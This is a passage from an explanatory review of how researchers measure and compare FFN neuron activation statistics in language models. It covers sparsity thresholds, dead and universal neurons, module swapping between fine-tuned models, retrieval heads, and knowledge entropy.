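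In gated layers, measured sparsity also depends on which number researchers compare with the cut-off. Methods for reducing FFN computation, such as *SGA-Sparse* (2026), can't rely on the product of gate and key, because computing it already requires both input matrices. They often use the gate's output instead. If the gate's output is 0.05 and the key's reading is 10, their product is 0.5, so with a cut-off of 0.1 the neuron is inactive by its gate but active by its product. Two papers can therefore correctly report different sparsity for the same model.

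Instead of using a fixed cut-off, Szatkowski and colleagues sort a layer's activations on one token by absolute size and count the largest as active, taking just enough to reach a share p of the total. On token 3 of the table, the activations are 4, 1 and 0, so only A is active with p = 0.8, while both A and B are active with p = 0.9. On the other tokens, B is active with either value of p, although its activation is still 1. Whether a neuron counts as active therefore depends on the other activations in the layer. A single huge activation can make all the others seem negligible, and Szatkowski and colleagues suspect that this explains some extreme readings in the gates of Gemma3-27B.

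To choose p, they set the inactive neurons to zero and lower p step by step to find the highest sparsity at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. They call this the critical sparsity. "Active" then means roughly "needed for this task", which is closer to what most researchers want to know. But measuring activity this way requires an intervention and a benchmark, and the result varies with the benchmark. In LLaDA, the critical sparsity was about 51% on WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, and 83% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

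Small differences in activation counts are hard to interpret. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) compares ordinary prompts with prompts that elicit step-by-step reasoning. On a set of algebra problems, the ordinary prompts activated about 820,000 of Llama-3.1-70B's roughly 2.3 million FFN neurons (36%), and the step-by-step prompts activated about 790,000 (34%). A different cut-off for counting a neuron as active could easily change the ratio by more than that. The difference was largest in the last third of the layers, which is more informative because the same counting rule applied to every layer.

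In models that split each FFN into experts, the activation ratio also depends on whether the denominator includes all neurons in the layer or only those in the selected experts. If a layer uses 8 of its 128 experts on a token and half of their neurons are active, the ratio is 50% over the selected experts' neurons but only about 3% over all neurons in the layer.

### Which text?

A neuron's activation frequency depends on the text sample as well as the neuron. Suppose the text in the table contained its third token four times instead of once, and A's activation was 4 each time. A's frequency would rise from 0.25 to 4/7, or 0.57, and its mean from 1 to 2.3, although the model is the same. Some tokens in real text are common enough to have this effect. The most extreme case is the special token that marks the beginning of a text. Voita and colleagues excluded it when they looked for the words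 that trigger each neuron, because it accounted for most of the activations of many neurons.

Position has a similar effect. In a model that Cetin and colleagues trained to be sparse, the first few tokens of a text activated far more neurons than later ones. A sample of many short texts would therefore show a higher activation ratio than a few long texts made of the same kinds of words. The number of active neurons also varied with the type of word. It was lowest for parts of web links, like "doi" and "nih", and beginnings of contractions, like "doesn", and highest for words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde". Cetin and colleagues suggest that the model does more computation for tokens that carry a lot of information, which is a more general explanation than that it looks up facts about Vermont and formaldehyde.

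A neuron's activation frequency over a mixed sample can hide which type of text activates it, so some studies compute the frequency separately for each type. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) does this for programming languages, using a method other researchers developed for natural languages. Suppose one neuron is active on 40% of tokens in Python code and never in Java, while another is active on 20% of tokens in both. In a sample with equal amounts of each language, both neurons have a frequency of 0.2. To distinguish them, the method divides each neuron's frequencies by their sum, which gives (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and calculates the entropy, which measures how evenly the values are spread. The entropy is 0 bits for the first neuron and 1 bit for the second. The method classifies neurons with low entropy as language-specific.

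Sample size matters most for dead neurons. Suppose a neuron is active on one token in five million, at random. The probability that it stays inactive, and so looks dead, is about 82% over a million tokens and about 2% over 20 million. Voita and colleagues used over 20 million tokens, while Cetin and colleagues called a neuron dead if it was inactive for one training step of about a million tokens, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

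### The OPT survey

Voita and colleagues chose Meta's OPT models because they have ungated ReLU layers. The models range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. For each neuron and token, they recorded only whether the activation was zero. Their texts included Wikipedia articles, Reddit comments, mathematics problems and computer code. To identify dead neurons, they added more sources, such as legal texts and medical abstracts.

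In some layers in the first half of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of neurons were dead, and the living neurons there were active less often than elsewhere. Practically every neuron in the second half was alive. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their living neurons were active on fewer tokens. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers deal with a limited number of simple patterns, such as particular words, so a large model can reserve some neurons for single patterns and still have others left over. They suggest that later layers have to represent far more concepts than they have neurons, so every neuron has several uses. This explanation remains a hypothesis, but it fits the shallow patterns that Geva and colleagues found in the lower layers of their model. Voita and colleagues also note that some "dead" neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in their sample.

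The 350-million-parameter model had no dead neurons, unlike the models of every other size. It is the only one that rescales its vectors after each block instead of before it, which suggests that this design choice can prevent dead neurons.

To find neurons reserved for single words, Voita and colleagues looked for neurons triggered by only one to five tokens. Each of these tokens had to activate the neuron at least 95% of the times it appeared, and together they had to account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations. The largest model had 5,351 such token detectors, or about 0.2% of its 2.4 million neurons. Most of them responded to variants of one word, such as "weather", "Weather" and the same words with a space in front. No layer had detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but different layers detected different tokens, and together they covered over 10,000.

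The researchers then projected the detectors' value vectors onto the vocabulary. As in earlier work, the highest-scoring tokens were plausible next words. For example, the weather detector promotes "patterns" and "conditions". The lowest-scoring tokens included the triggers themselves. Over 80% of the detectors suppressed their own trigger, so when "weather" appears, the neuron makes "weather" less likely as the next word. This is useful because the residual stream starts out representing the current token and has to end up representing the next one, and it means that some neurons serve partly to remove information.

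Other models may do this differently. In the gated models that Gerstner and Schütze studied, neurons that remove the direction they read were mostly in the last layers, while Voita's detectors are in the first half of the network. These may not be the same kind of neuron, since Gerstner and Schütze compared weight vectors and Voita looked at activations. Still, Gerstner and Schütze doubt that findings from ungated models apply to gated ones.

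### Neurons that respond to position

Some OPT neurons were active only on the first few tokens of a text, whatever the text was about. To find more neurons like these, Voita and colleagues calculated the mutual information between a neuron's being active and the token's position, which measures how much knowing one tells you about the other. If f is the neuron's overall frequency and f(p) its frequency at position p, the mutual information is the average over all positions of

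f(p) log(f(p) / f) + (1 − f(p)) log((1 − f(p)) / (1 − f))

If neuron A from the table is active at position 3 in every text and never at positions 1, 2 and 4, then f is 0.25. The term for each silent position is log(1 / 0.75), and the term for position 3 is log(1 / 0.25). With natural logarithms, the average of the four terms is 0.56. For neuron B the average is zero, because B is always active and its activity therefore doesn't depend on position.

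Voita and colleagues called a neuron positional if its score was above 0.05. This threshold favours neurons that are active often. A neuron that is active on 5% of tokens in the first half of a text and on none in the second half would score less than 0.03, although its activity depends strongly on position.

Some positional neurons switch on and off depending on position. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons are each active over their own set of position ranges. The ranges are shifted relative to each other so that the ten neurons together cover all 2,048 positions, and none of them is redundant. Such patterns were common in the smaller models and absent from the largest ones, which used coarser signals, such as whether a token comes before or after some point. A small model trained without any explicit position information still developed positional neurons, though not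 the regularly alternating kind.

Positional neurons are hard to reconcile with the view that FFNs are key-value memories. The strongest of them respond to no textual pattern, and their value vectors don't seem to favour any meaningful set of words. The key-value formula still describes them, as it does every FFN neuron, but such a "memory" holds no knowledge about language or the world. Voita and colleagues conclude that the role of FFNs is still poorly understood. These neurons also make it harder to find stored facts using activation statistics, because a positional neuron can have a high activation frequency, mean and variance.

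### More recent measurements

ReLU has made something of a comeback, mainly because computers can skip or compress zeros. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BitSparse*, measured two models that use the square of ReLU, and *Stochastic activations* (2025) compares ReLU with Swish in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table shows the share of activations that are exactly zero:

| Source | Model | Function | Zeros |
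|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Nemotron-H-8B | Squared ReLU | 92.7% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Modded-NanoGPT, 162M | Squared ReLU | 82% |
| *Stochastic activations* | 1.5B | ReLU | 94.8% |
| *Stochastic activations* | 1.5B | Swish | almost none |
| Cetin and colleagues | 1.5B | ReLU in the gate | 84% |
| Cetin and colleagues | 1.5B, trained to be sparse | ReLU in the gate | 99.5% |

The two ordinary ReLU models with 1.5 billion parameters differ in sparsity by eleven percentage points, so size and activation function alone don't determine it. Sparsity also changes during training, as in Modded-NanoGPT, which started with about 50% zeros and quickly reached 82%. Once a model is trained, the average is stable. Over 256 batches of text, Nemotron's sparsity never fell below 91.8%. An average over so many tokens and neurons barely changes with the topic of the text, so any evidence in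 the activations that a model is using stored knowledge will have to come from smaller groups of neurons or tokens.

Many activations are also dispensable in models with Swish or GELU. Szatkowski and colleagues measured the critical sparsity of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, meaning the share of activations each model can do without, and found that it tends to rise with model size. Within a gated FFN, the product of gate and key tolerated the most zeros. Critical sparsity can be high even if no activation is exactly zero.

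Cetin and colleagues made models sparse by adding a training penalty proportional to the average absolute activation. A mild penalty reduced the average number of neurons each token activated per layer from 911 to 29, while average accuracy on seven reasoning tasks went from 46.4% to 46.2%. Performance declined noticeably only when fewer than about 0.5% of neurons were active. The token that activated the most neurons in a layer often activated more than ten times the average number.

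Over 30% of the neurons in the sparse model were dead. Cetin and colleagues tried to revive them by partly resetting their gate weights after every training step, which nearly eliminated dead neurons. The average number of active neurons stayed at 29, and accuracy rose slightly, to 46.6%. So a low average number of active neurons doesn't imply that many neurons are dead.

Nobody can run a normal language model on every possible text, so nobody can confirm that a neuron in it is truly dead. *Revisiting Transformers through the Lens of Low Entropy and Dynamic Sparsity* (Ren and Liu, 2025) avoids this problem by using small transformers that handle sequences of five characters from a five-character alphabet, and running them on all 3,125 possible sequences. In the largest model, nearly 10% of neurons were never active, so truly dead neurons exist, at least in toy models. An average sequence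 activated about 15% of the neurons in the largest model, compared with more than 40% in the smallest, which matches the trend with size in OPT.

Cetin and colleagues also found that activity varies with depth. In their mildly penalised model, the first two layers were the least active, and the number of active neurons peaked around layer 6 of 28. They note that this fits earlier work that places much of a model's reasoning and knowledge retrieval in the early-middle layers. But in the unpenalised model, which did equally well on the tasks, the peak was around layer 13. Either the penalty moved knowledge retrieval to earlier layers, or the most active layers are not necessarily where retrieval happens.

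## How are activation statistics compared between models?

Researchers can compare one model's activations on two texts neuron by neuron, but a neuron in one model usually has no direct counterpart in another. If researchers train the same architecture twice on the same data, starting from different random weights, neuron 500 of a layer may respond to commas in the first model and to place names in the second.

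An FFN's output is a sum over its neurons, so renumbering them doesn't change the function the layer computes, as long as each key moves with its value. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) calls this permutation symmetry. Training doesn't favour one numbering over another, so which neuron ends up with which role depends on chance.

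The same paper describes a second symmetry, in the size of activations. In a ReLU layer, multiplying a neuron's key by ten and dividing its value by ten leaves the function unchanged. For neuron 2 of the toy network, this changes the activation from 2 to 20 and the value from (0, 0.5) to (0, 0.05), so the neuron still contributes (0, 1). Its activation frequency stays the same, but its mean activation is ten times as high and its variance a hundred times as high. Gated neurons can be rescaled in the same way, because the key's dot product with the input is a factor in their activation. A difference in mean activation between two separately trained models may therefore have no effect on what they compute. The measure of impact in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* avoids this problem by including the length of the value vector.

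Models that descend from the same trained model keep its neuron numbering, so researchers can compare neuron 500 in one with neuron 500 in another. For separate training runs, researchers have to match neurons by what they respond to. If the models also differ in size, some neurons in the larger one will have no match, so researchers usually compare distributions instead, such as the share of dead neurons in each OPT model.

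### Matching neurons by correlation

Researchers match neurons by running both models on the same text and calculating the Pearson correlation between the activations of one neuron from each. The correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, and their overall size doesn't affect it. If a neuron in the first model has activations of 0, 0, 4 and 0 on four tokens, a neuron in the second model with 0, 0, 1 and 0 correlates perfectly with it, while one with 1, 0, 1 and 0 has a correlation of 0.58.

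Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, used this method on recurrent networks, which preceded transformers. They trained three models on different thirds of a dataset and ranked each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another model. They assumed that if a property is important, several models will each have a neuron for it. The top neurons included some that track a word's position in the sentence, and a second method, which used labelled data, also identified these neurons.

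A neuron's highest correlation is hard to interpret on its own, because with tens of thousands of candidates every neuron will find something that resembles it. Two layers may also carry the same information in different mixtures, so that no neuron in one has a real counterpart in the other. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, therefore subtract a baseline. They multiply the activations of each layer by a random matrix, which replaces the neurons with random mixtures of neurons, and find the highest correlation with any mixture. The excess correlation of neuron i is

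excess(i) = average over the other models of [highest correlation of i with a neuron − highest correlation of i with a random mixture]

If a neuron's best match has a correlation of 0.8 in every other model, but the best random mixture reaches 0.5, the excess is 0.3. A high excess means each of the other models has a single neuron that responds to the same inputs.

Gurnee and colleagues ran five GPT2-medium models, which differed only in the random seed that sets their starting weights, on 100 million tokens. With 98,304 neurons per model, each pair of models required nearly ten billion correlations. In the first model, 1,253 neurons, or about 1.3%, had an excess correlation above 0.5. Gurnee and colleagues call these neurons universal, though they say that no principled threshold exists. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small. The models being compared had the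 same architecture and training data, which makes matches easier to find.

Universal neurons are usually inactive but occasionally respond very strongly. The most common type, found mostly in the first two layers, responds to a particular word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, there is a neuron that responds to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens that start with it. Other universal neurons respond to the previous token, to position, to grammatical features such as negation, or to topics such as places in Japan or Canada. The topic neurons might be related to facts, but the rest don't seem to be.

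Neurons that are active on almost every token had low excess correlations. These neurons account for a large part of a layer's activation ratio, so two separately trained models can have the same ratio even though most of the neurons that produce it have no counterpart in the other model.

### When universal neurons appear, and what happens without them

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied the same score to five GPT-2 small models at three checkpoints, meaning saved copies from different stages of training. The checkpoints were a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. This is the percentage of neurons that count as universal, for three thresholds:

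| Excess correlation above | 100,000 steps | 200,000 steps | 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Most universal neurons therefore appear in the first quarter of training. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 cuts their number by almost 80%, so the count at any one threshold doesn't mean much, but the growth over time looks similar in every row.

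Neurons keep the same numbering across checkpoints of one model, so Nandan and colleagues could also follow individual neurons during training. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The figure was over 90% in the last two layers and lowest in layers 3 to 5.

Nandan and colleagues then set neurons' outputs to zero. Removing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially and made them worse, while removing the non-universal ones changed them very little. Taken at face value, this means GPT-2 small can do without about 95% of its 36,864 neurons, which is hard to believe. But they also call the non-universal neurons a control group, which may mean they removed only as many of these as there are universal neurons. In that case the result would be much less surprising, though it would still show that universal neurons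 matter more than others.

Removing universal neurons from the first layer did by far the most damage. The paper concludes that these neurons encode critical low-level information. But the damage could also be large because every later layer reads the first layer's output, which gives an error there more opportunities to spread. Either way, these neurons mostly detect words and pieces of words, so the result provides little evidence about where a model stores facts.

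### Matching across families and sizes

Gurnee and colleagues thought neurons would be difficult to match between model families, because each family tokenizes text differently. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by aligning activations to shared positions in the text. They compared Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 models of roughly equal size on about 10 million tokens. They kept only pairs of neurons that were each other's closest match, and called these neurons Rosetta neurons.

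The number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, ten times as many neurons yield about four times as many matches, so the share of neurons that match falls by about 60%. This held for models with 100 million to 30 billion parameters. Untrained networks had very few matches and showed no trend with size, so the matching procedure alone doesn't create the pattern.

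Dravid and colleagues suggest that as a model grows, more features get a neuron of their own, but the number of features that have to share neurons grows faster. Neurons with a feature to themselves look alike in different models, while shared neurons mix features in ways that vary from model to model. In support of this, they found that matched neurons became more selective in larger models. They used one neuron in Pythia-6.9B, matched with one in OPT, to pick out JavaScript functions from a mixed collection of code. The functions that activated it most were almost exactly the JavaScript ones (an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect), while an unmatched neuron that also responds to JavaScript scored 0.09. Dravid and colleagues warn against treating matched neurons as a complete account of what models have in common.

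Researchers can also align whole networks. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) uses two methods, which look for the renumbering of neurons that brings either the weights or the activations of two networks as close together as possible. This gives every neuron a partner, but judging by the GPT-2 results, most of the matches would be poor.

Learned features are also hard to match, though less so than neurons. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds share only some of their features. *SharedSAE* (2026) therefore trains a single dictionary of features for several models at once. It also reports that the entries of the residual stream vector match poorly between models. The median absolute correlation is only 0.14, even when each entry in one model is paired with its best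 match in the other.

Researchers could look for partial matches between models of very different sizes, but Gurnee and colleagues point out that calculating all the correlations takes a lot of computation. Researchers can instead compare summary statistics, but these are hard to interpret when the models differ in several ways. For example, in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) found a much higher share of active neurons in Phi-3.5 than in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They attribute this to Phi-3.5's smaller size, which would fit the trend in OPT. But the models also come from different companies and were trained on different data, and a comparison of three averages can't separate these causes.

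### Models with a shared starting point

Most comparisons of activation statistics avoid these difficulties by using fine-tuned versions of one model. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. It usually changes the weights only slightly, so a neuron in one version corresponds to the neuron at the same position in another.

Tanwar and colleagues compared pretrained models with versions fine-tuned for general instructions and for medicine, on 100 million tokens of medical articles. They counted a neuron as active if its gate's output was above zero. In every layer, models from the same family had almost the same share of active neurons, although the researchers had expected the medical models to use more. To check whether the same neurons were active, they wrote each layer as a string of ones and zeros and measured the edit distance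 between the models' strings, which is the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. The distance was small in all families.

Edit distance is an odd choice here because it allows insertions and deletions. Turning 0101 into 1010 takes only two edits (delete the first 0 and add a 0 at the end), although all four neurons have changed state. Counting the positions that differ would be stricter, and the fixed numbering of the neurons makes this possible.

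A different test found less stability. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) identifies the 200 most important neurons for a task before and after instruction tuning. For naming capitals, only 29 of the 200 neurons were the same in Llama-3.2-1B, and 58 in Qwen2.5-3B. Chance would produce an overlap of less than one neuron, so the two sets are clearly related, but fine-tuning replaced most of the top 200. This is compatible with the results of Tanwar and colleagues, since small changes in many neurons can reorder a ranking without switching many of them on or off. A neuron can therefore keep its index and general behaviour while its importance for a particular task changes.

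*Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) compares versions of a base model after fine-tuning and finds that attention activations look similar while FFN activations differ. It concludes that the versions differ in their "task-specific knowledge regions". But that conclusion follows only if FFN activations reflect knowledge, which the comparison doesn't test.

### Short texts against long texts

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Long Helps Short*, went further and combined activation statistics with an intervention. They wanted to know how the length of the texts used for fine-tuning affects a model. They started from a version of Llama-3-8B whose developers had trained it further on long texts, so that it accepts prompts of up to 512,000 tokens. They fine-tuned copies of it on five datasets, with a budget of one billion tokens each, and tested the results on nine benchmarks with short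 prompts:

| Fine-tuning data | Average length in tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 568 | 53.4% |
| Tulu-v2 | 1,759 | 57.5% |
| LongAlpaca | 9,358 | 58.2% |
| LongMIT | 78,716 | 57.8% |
| ChatQA2 | 9,548 | 58.3% |

The models fine-tuned on long texts did better on average, although the benchmarks use short prompts. Zheng and colleagues call this counterintuitive because further pretraining on long texts tends to harm performance on short ones. But the Tulu-v2 model is less than a point behind the long-text models, so most of the gap is due to UltraChat.

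The analysis of the models' internals mainly compared the UltraChat model with the ChatQA2 model, which have the lowest and highest average scores. Besides differing in text length, UltraChat consists of chat conversations, while ChatQA2 was designed to improve how models answer questions using documents. UltraChat also has only 118 million tokens, so a budget of one billion tokens means going through it about eight times, whereas ChatQA2 has 1.2 billion tokens and wouldn't repeat. Any difference between the two models could come from the length of the texts, the type of task or the repetition.

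### The FFN statistics and the FFN swap

Zheng and colleagues studied the FFN using World Capital, a set of questions of the form "What is the capital of X?". In both models, the mean and variance of the activations generally rose with depth, while sparsity rose towards the middle layers and then fell. The ChatQA2 model had a higher mean, a higher variance and lower sparsity than the UltraChat model. Zheng and colleagues interpret a higher mean as greater sensitivity to knowledge cues, a higher variance as more specialised neurons, and lower sparsity as the use of more neurons.

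They then tried module swapping, which replaces all the FFN weights of one model with those of another and leaves everything else unchanged. This only makes sense for models with a common ancestor, because an FFN from a separately trained model would use a different coordinate system for its inputs and outputs. Giving the UltraChat model the FFNs of the ChatQA2 model raised its accuracy on the capitals from 90.55% to 92.91%. The reverse swap lowered the ChatQA2 model's accuracy from 92.52% to 90.55%.

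These percentages fit a test with 254 questions, so the swaps changed the totals by six and five correct answers. Zheng and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with different random seeds and also tried 200 questions on geography, culture, history and other subjects from Google's Natural Questions dataset. These are the averages:

| FFN weights from | All other weights from | Capitals | Natural Questions |
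|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | UltraChat | 90.0% | 40.7% |
| ChatQA2 | UltraChat | 92.4% | 45.7% |
| UltraChat | ChatQA2 | 90.6% | 46.9% |
| ChatQA2 | ChatQA2 | 92.6% | 50.6% |

On the capitals questions, the score depends almost entirely on where the FFN weights come from. The differences are larger than the variation between runs, but every run used the same questions, so the effect might not be as large for other facts. On Natural Questions, which tests other facts, the two original models differ by about ten points. The FFN weights account for roughly four or five of those points, and the other weights, mainly attention, account for the rest.

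A swap can also lower a score because the two halves of the hybrid model don't fit together well. A poor fit can't explain the improvements, so they are better evidence than the drops. The experiment supports the claim that fine-tuning on ChatQA2 produced FFN weights that are better for recalling facts than fine-tuning on UltraChat did. It doesn't show whether ChatQA2 improved the FFNs or UltraChat damaged them, because Zheng and colleagues don't give a score for the model they started from.

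### Do the statistics mean what they seem to mean?

The swap doesn't test the three interpretations of the activation statistics, because changing the weights can affect the mean, the variance, the answers and many other things at once. To find out whether the statistics affect the answers, researchers would have to change the activations themselves, for example by scaling them up in the UltraChat model, and see whether it then recalls more capitals.

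If a higher mean showed sensitivity to knowledge cues, it should appear only when the model needs knowledge. But Zheng and colleagues compared the two models only on questions about capitals, so the ChatQA2 model's activations might be higher on all text.

Specialisation means that different neurons respond to different inputs, which variance doesn't necessarily capture. Take two neurons and two tokens:

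| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised: neuron P | 4 | 0 |
| Specialised: neuron Q | 0 | 4 |
| Unspecialised: neuron P | 4 | 4 |
| Unspecialised: neuron Q | 0 | 0 |

Neurons that behave differently can have the same pooled statistics. For example, two neurons measured on two tokens might each have an activation of 4 on a different token and 0 on the other, or one neuron might have 4 on both tokens and the other 0 on both. In either case, the four activations together have a mean of 2, a variance of 4 and a sparsity of 50%. Calculating the variance of each neuron separately would distinguish the two cases, but Zheng and colleagues give one figure per layer without explaining how they combined the neurons.

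Measured sparsity depends on the cut-off for counting an activation as zero, which the paper doesn't state. Its formula for the FFN has no gate, although Llama-3's FFN has one, so it is unclear whether the reported activations are the gate outputs or the products of the gate outputs and the linear projection.

Zheng and colleagues' own data offer a further test. They fine-tuned more models on mixtures of the two datasets and compared their FFN statistics with those of the model trained only on UltraChat:

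| Share of ChatQA2 in the mixture | Change in mean | Change in variance | Change in sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.29 | 1.89 | −0.58 |
| 20% | 0.31 | 2.06 | −0.51 |
| 50% | 0.27 | 1.83 | −0.46 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 1.26 | −0.23 |
| 100% | 0.15 | 0.88 | −0.48 |

The units are unclear, but the ranking of the models is informative. The mean and variance are highest when a fifth of the data comes from ChatQA2, and they decline as that share grows. If they measured how well a model draws on its knowledge, the 20% model should do best on knowledge questions. But the model trained only on ChatQA2, which had the smallest increases in mean and variance, did best on MMLU, a broad exam that Zheng and colleagues consider mainly a test of stored knowledge. Sparsity doesn't fall steadily as the share of long texts increases, although Zheng and colleagues say it does.

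The swap reasonably supports the claim about the FFN weights, but it is still an assumption that the mean reflects sensitivity and the variance reflects specialisation. The results for the mixtures are evidence against using either statistic to measure how well a model recalls facts.

### The attention side

Zheng and colleagues also swapped the attention weights, this time testing the models on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Giving the UltraChat model the ChatQA2 model's attention weights raised its accuracy from 54.7% to 67.8%. The reverse swap lowered the ChatQA2 model's accuracy from 68.8% to 65.2%.

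The ChatQA2 attention weights are enough to close nearly all of the 14-point gap, but swapping them out of the ChatQA2 model lowers its score by less than four points. So its other weights, including its FFNs, are also enough to close most of the gap on their own. This weakens the idea that mathematical reasoning depends on attention while factual recall depends on the FFN, and Zheng and colleagues didn't check it by swapping FFNs on GSM8K or attention weights on the capitals. The test may also have used only 64 problems, since the GSM8K scores of all five fine-tuned models are multiples of 1/64. If so, the original gap is nine problems.

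To see what had changed inside the attention blocks, they used two statistics. The first is the retrieval score, which *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced to find heads that copy information from the prompt. Wu and colleagues hide a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and ask a question that only this sentence answers. Whenever the model writes a token of the needle, they check whether the head's largest attention weight is on that same token in the hidden sentence. If so, the head has copied it. The score is the share of the needle's tokens that the head copies, so a head that copies 13 out of 17 scores 0.76. They average this over about 600 tests and call a head a retrieval head if its average is above 0.1.

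Between 3% and 6% of heads passed this threshold in the models tested. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads brought accuracy on the needle test below 50%, while disabling random heads had a much smaller effect. Disabling retrieval heads made little difference when the model answered questions from what it had learned in training.

Wu and colleagues also found that the scores of corresponding heads correlated above 0.8 between a base model and its fine-tuned versions, but below 0.1 between model families, which they attribute to different pretraining. But the heads in a layer have an arbitrary order, just like its neurons, so two separately trained models could have equally good retrieval heads in different positions and still show a correlation close to zero.

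Zheng and colleagues used unrelated text of at most 512 tokens. The scores of all heads added up to 16.94 in the ChatQA2 model and 15.39 in the UltraChat model. Of the 46 heads above 0.1, 35 scored higher in the ChatQA2 model and 11 in the UltraChat model. This total is consistent with *DeCoRe* (2024), which found that just under 50 heads passed the threshold in each of several models, including Llama-3-8B.

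Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, so the totals average about 0.0165 and 0.0150 per head. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) reports that a training method aimed at retrieval heads raised the average in the related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.017 to 0.020. The difference between Zheng and colleagues' models is about half as large, which is noticeable given that neither dataset targets these heads. Most of the difference appears with a small amount of long text. A mixture with 20% ChatQA2 reached a total of 16.58, and one with 90% scored highest, at 17.31.

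The retrieval score counts only literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score can miss heads that help a model paraphrase or reason about a passage, and that the heads it finds often don't carry over to other subject areas. The score is therefore a weak explanation for better results in mathematics, where a model has to do more than repeat parts of the question.

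The other statistic is attention entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention. If αⱼ is the share of attention that goes to token j, the entropy is −Σ αⱼ log αⱼ. It is 0 when all attention goes to one token and log 4 (about 1.39) when the head divides it equally among four. In layers 10, 12 and 18 to 30, the ChatQA2 model had higher entropy than the UltraChat model while working through a problem and lower entropy while giving the answer. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as flexible reasoning followed by a confident answer, though they say they use entropy as a proxy, not a causal explanation. The maximum entropy depends on the number of tokens, so a model that writes longer solutions can have higher entropy even if its reasoning is no more flexible.

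### When the prompt contradicts the weights

Finally, Zheng and colleagues gave the models a conflict test like the one about Warsaw and London. A typical prompt first tells the model to accept as new knowledge that Shijiazhuang is a city in the USA, and then asks whether Shijiazhuang is in China. They counted an answer as correct if it agreed with the real world, so high accuracy means that the model relied on its weights. They also made similar tests on other subjects:

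| Subject | Fine-tuned on UltraChat | Fine-tuned on ChatQA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | 99.8% | 50% |
| Sport | 77% | 48% |
| Celebrities | 65% | 44% |
| Technology | 59% | 34% |

In all four subjects, the model fine-tuned on long texts was more likely to go along with the prompt, and the one fine-tuned on short texts was more likely to answer from memory. Zheng and colleagues call these tendencies overconfidence in contextual and parametric knowledge, respectively. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) similarly argues that informative context during training makes a model learn to rely on the context instead of storing information in its weights.

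"Overconfidence" may be too strong a word for the ChatQA2 model. If all the questions resemble the one about Shijiazhuang, a model that always accepted the prompt's false statement would score 0%, and this model scored between 34% and 50%. The prompt also tells the model to accept the false statement, so some of its answers may reflect that instruction more than a preference for written sources. ChatQA2's training on questions about documents probably encourages this behaviour however long the documents are. Results for mixtures of the two datasets were mostly in between, though they didn't change smoothly, and an equal mixture did best on GSM8K.

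The conflict test also shows that FFN statistics are a poor guide to whether a model will use its memory or the prompt. On the questions about capitals, the ChatQA2 model had a higher mean, higher variance and more active neurons than the UltraChat model, and it recalled slightly more capitals. But it followed false prompts more often, the opposite of what we would expect if these statistics measured how much a model uses its memory.

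## How do activation statistics change during pretraining, and does that affect learning?

Researchers can also compare a model with its own earlier checkpoints, as Nandan and colleagues did with GPT-2. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge and varied collection of text. Much of this work uses the OLMo models because the Allen Institute for AI has published many of their pretraining checkpoints, along with the training data.

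In *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) wanted to explain why models seem to learn new facts less readily late in pretraining. They suspected that a model gradually relies on fewer of its FFN neurons, and devised a statistic called knowledge entropy to test this.

### Calculating knowledge entropy

The calculation starts with each neuron's average absolute activation over a text sample. Kim and colleagues average over the tokens of each document and then over the documents. They use absolute values because OLMo's neurons are gated, so their activations can be negative. Dividing each average by the sum of the averages in the layer gives every neuron a share pᵢ. The entropy of the layer is

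H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

and the model's knowledge entropy is the sum of H over all layers.

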